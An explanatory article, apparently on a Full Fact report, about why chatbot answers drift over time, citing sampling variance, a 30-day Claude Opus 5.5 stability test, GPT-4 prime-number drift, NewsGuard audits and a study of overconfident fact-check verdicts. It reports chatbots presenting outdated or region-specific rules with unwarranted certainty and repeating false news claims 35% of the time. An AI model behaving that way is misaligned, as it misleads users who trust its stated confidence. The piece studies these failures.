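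The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims about the sensitive subjects. They were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. The title is therefore more dramatic than the overall result.

Chatbots were also sometimes more certain than they should have been. They presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy, and several stated rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. For example, prescriptions are free in Scotland, but most working-age adults in England pay for them. If the question does not show where the user lives, then instead of simply saying "you have to pay", a chatbot should mention the difference or ask.

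Full Fact's transparency criterion can catch a missing caveat of this kind, but it doesn't measure calibration.

### Why an answer changes overnight

Sampling can change a chatbot's answer from one day to the next even if the chatbot itself hasn't changed. Suppose a chatbot has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each day. The chance that it is wrong one day and right the next is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Over 70 days there are 69 pairs of consecutive days, so we would expect about six changes from wrong to right on that one question.

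*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes a more controlled test, which illustrates how hard it is to detect a real change. NinjaHawk, a pseudonymous developer, first asked Claude Opus 5.5 each of 2,336 maths and science questions four times. On about 97% of them, the model was right all four times or wrong all four times. NinjaHawk then chose 78 questions that the model sometimes got right and ran them every day with fixed prompts, marking and software.

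Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Neither difference was statistically significant. Each comparison has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the test would reliably detect only changes of about five points or more. That is still quite sensitive, because borderline questions make up only about 3% of the original set, and a five-point drop on those questions alone would lower the score on the full set by about 0.15 points. But the test could miss a new failure on questions that the model used to answer correctly every time.

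Companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou had found that GPT-4's success at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of lost capability, since slightly different prompts could still bring it out. If every number tested is prime, a model that switches its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime" will score far lower without having become worse at arithmetic. Researchers who repeat a single prompt on newer models could also mistake a change in behaviour for a loss of capability.

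Results from public chatbots can also change because a search tool finds better pages or the company alters the hidden instructions that tell the chatbot how to respond. NewsGuard (2025), which audits ten leading chatbots every month, found that they repeated false claims about controversial news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Those chatbots have since changed, but the increase is a warning that a product can get worse on one measure while its underlying models improve on others. Possible causes include less reliable search results, harder news topics and a greater readiness to answer, and the overall rate isn't enough to tell them apart.

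Laboratory tests can isolate a cause more easily. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about British public services, similar to some of Full Fact's. When the prompt included examples to follow, the answers became shorter and less accurate. The testers could attribute the change to the examples because they controlled the prompt, but they couldn't tell how often ordinary users write such prompts.

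Tests on real users' questions also give reason to doubt models' stated confidence. In a study by the company Lenz, models checked factual claims and reported high confidence in most of their verdicts, yet often disagreed with one another. They agreed much more often on claims where every model was confident. A user who asks only one chatbot doesn't know whether other models are confident, and that chatbot's own high confidence is a poor guide to whether another would give the same verdict.

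Full Fact plans more reports over the next year. It could narrow down why answers change by asking each question several times a day, which would show how much the answers vary through sampling alone, and by saving the pages each chatbot cites. Where a company offers a fixed version of its model, the testers could also ask that version the same question without search. If the fixed version's answers stay the same while the chatbot's change, the cause is probably the search tool, the hidden instructions or an update to the model.
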